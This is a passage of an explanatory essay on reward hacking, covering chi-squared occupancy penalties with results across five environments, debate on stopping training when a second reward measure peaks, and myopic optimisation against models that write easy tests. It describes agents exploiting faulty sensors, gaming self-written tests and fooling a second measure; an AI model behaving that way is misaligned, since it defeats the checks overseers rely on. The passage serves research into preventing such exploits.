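Small changes in action can add up to a large change in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that treats a simulated diabetic patient and whose proxy reward favours saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

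Their penalty uses the χ² divergence. To calculate it, divide the new policy's visit frequency by the reference policy's, subtract 1, and average the result over the new policy's visits. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The formula holds only if the new policy goes nowhere that the reference policy never goes.

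In the cleaning example, the reference policy is the randomly moving agent from the earlier sample, which tidied on half its steps and stood at the faulty sensor once in 10,000, so r is 0.98. Sitting at the sensor constantly raises the proxy by 18.7 standard deviations, but χ² is 9,999 and the square-root term deducted is 19.6, so the bracket is about −1. Tidying constantly raises the proxy by only 0.98, but χ² is 1 and the deduction is 0.2, which leaves 0.78. An agent that maximises the bracket would therefore tidy rather than sit at the sensor. The KL divergence for sitting at the sensor would be only 9.2, because it grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio.

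Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. These are the median true rewards for some of them, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
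| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the policy it started from. A penalty on actions prevented this but brought no real improvement in epidemic or glucose control. A penalty on the states and actions visited achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, and about a ninth of it in epidemic control. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the chatbot's small gain comes from using χ² instead of KL. The two penalties differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

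The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it shows each one at the weight that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight another way. Under the theory, the recommended weight depends on r, which the developer would also have to estimate. However, χ² penalties did well over a wider range of weights than KL penalties on actions did.

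### Stopping when a second measure peaks

Developers might use a second measure, such as a separate reward model or a small set of expert judgements, to choose the penalty weight or the stopping point. In an online discussion, a participant argued to Turner that this only changes the target. If developers stop when the second measure is high, they select for the sum of the two measures, and a policy that exploits both will do best.

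Turner replied that the two processes work very differently. Training adjusts the network to raise the reward and never uses the second measure. He also thought choosing among runs was too weak to matter much. Picking one of 12 training runs supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection.

By the best-of-n sampling argument, choosing the best of 12 runs can make any kind of result at most 12 times as likely. If one run in 1,000 would produce a model that fools the second measure, the chance of ending up with such a model is at most 1.2%. But if half of all runs would produce one, and the second measure always ranks these models highest, the developer will choose one more than 99.9% of the time. Turner is right that a few bits of selection can't create a rare deception, but they are enough to select a common one.

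How common this is depends largely on whether the two measures share their flaws. Two reward models trained on the same raters' judgements will probably both overrate a confident tone, and training on one will raise the other's score even without selection. The second measure also loses its independence with use. A developer who picks the best of 12 runs and changes the training method in response, ten times over, has applied up to 36 bits of selection. Another participant suggested an experiment in the style of Gao and colleagues that would train two proxies on different samples from the same gold model, then use one to provide the reward and the other to determine when to stop.

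### Correcting the reward or limiting the optimisation

Developers already use mild limits on optimisation, such as the KL penalty that is standard in training on human feedback. Stronger limits appeal to them less. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers making agents optimise less strongly in use, on the theory that exploits take more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour. It rejects the idea as a poor trade-off because weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution on every task, including those with a sound reward.

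The plan is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training looks. A model that first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them can get more reward later by writing easy tests now. In the method the plan describes, from Farquhar and colleagues (2025), training on each step ignores what happens beyond a short horizon, and an overseer's approval of the step accounts for longer-term effects. The model then gets no credit for easy tests unless the overseer approves of them. In their experiments, this avoided exploits that take several steps to set up. The method also changes which policy is optimal, much as a discount factor below 0.63 made tidying the best policy for the cleaning agent. It can't prevent an exploit that gets its reward within a single step.

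The plan describes one company's intentions, and how a company trains its models under commercial pressure may differ. The incentives seem to favour correcting the reward. Repairing a faulty test removes only the score that the model gained by cheating, and the model can keep improving on everything else. Strengthening the penalty sacrifices some performance everywhere, and customers who compare models by their scores will see that loss more easily than the exploits it prevented. If rivals don't accept the same limit, the cautious developer alone takes the loss. However, repairs fix only the flaws that someone has noticed, while a limit on optimisation also gives some protection against the others.
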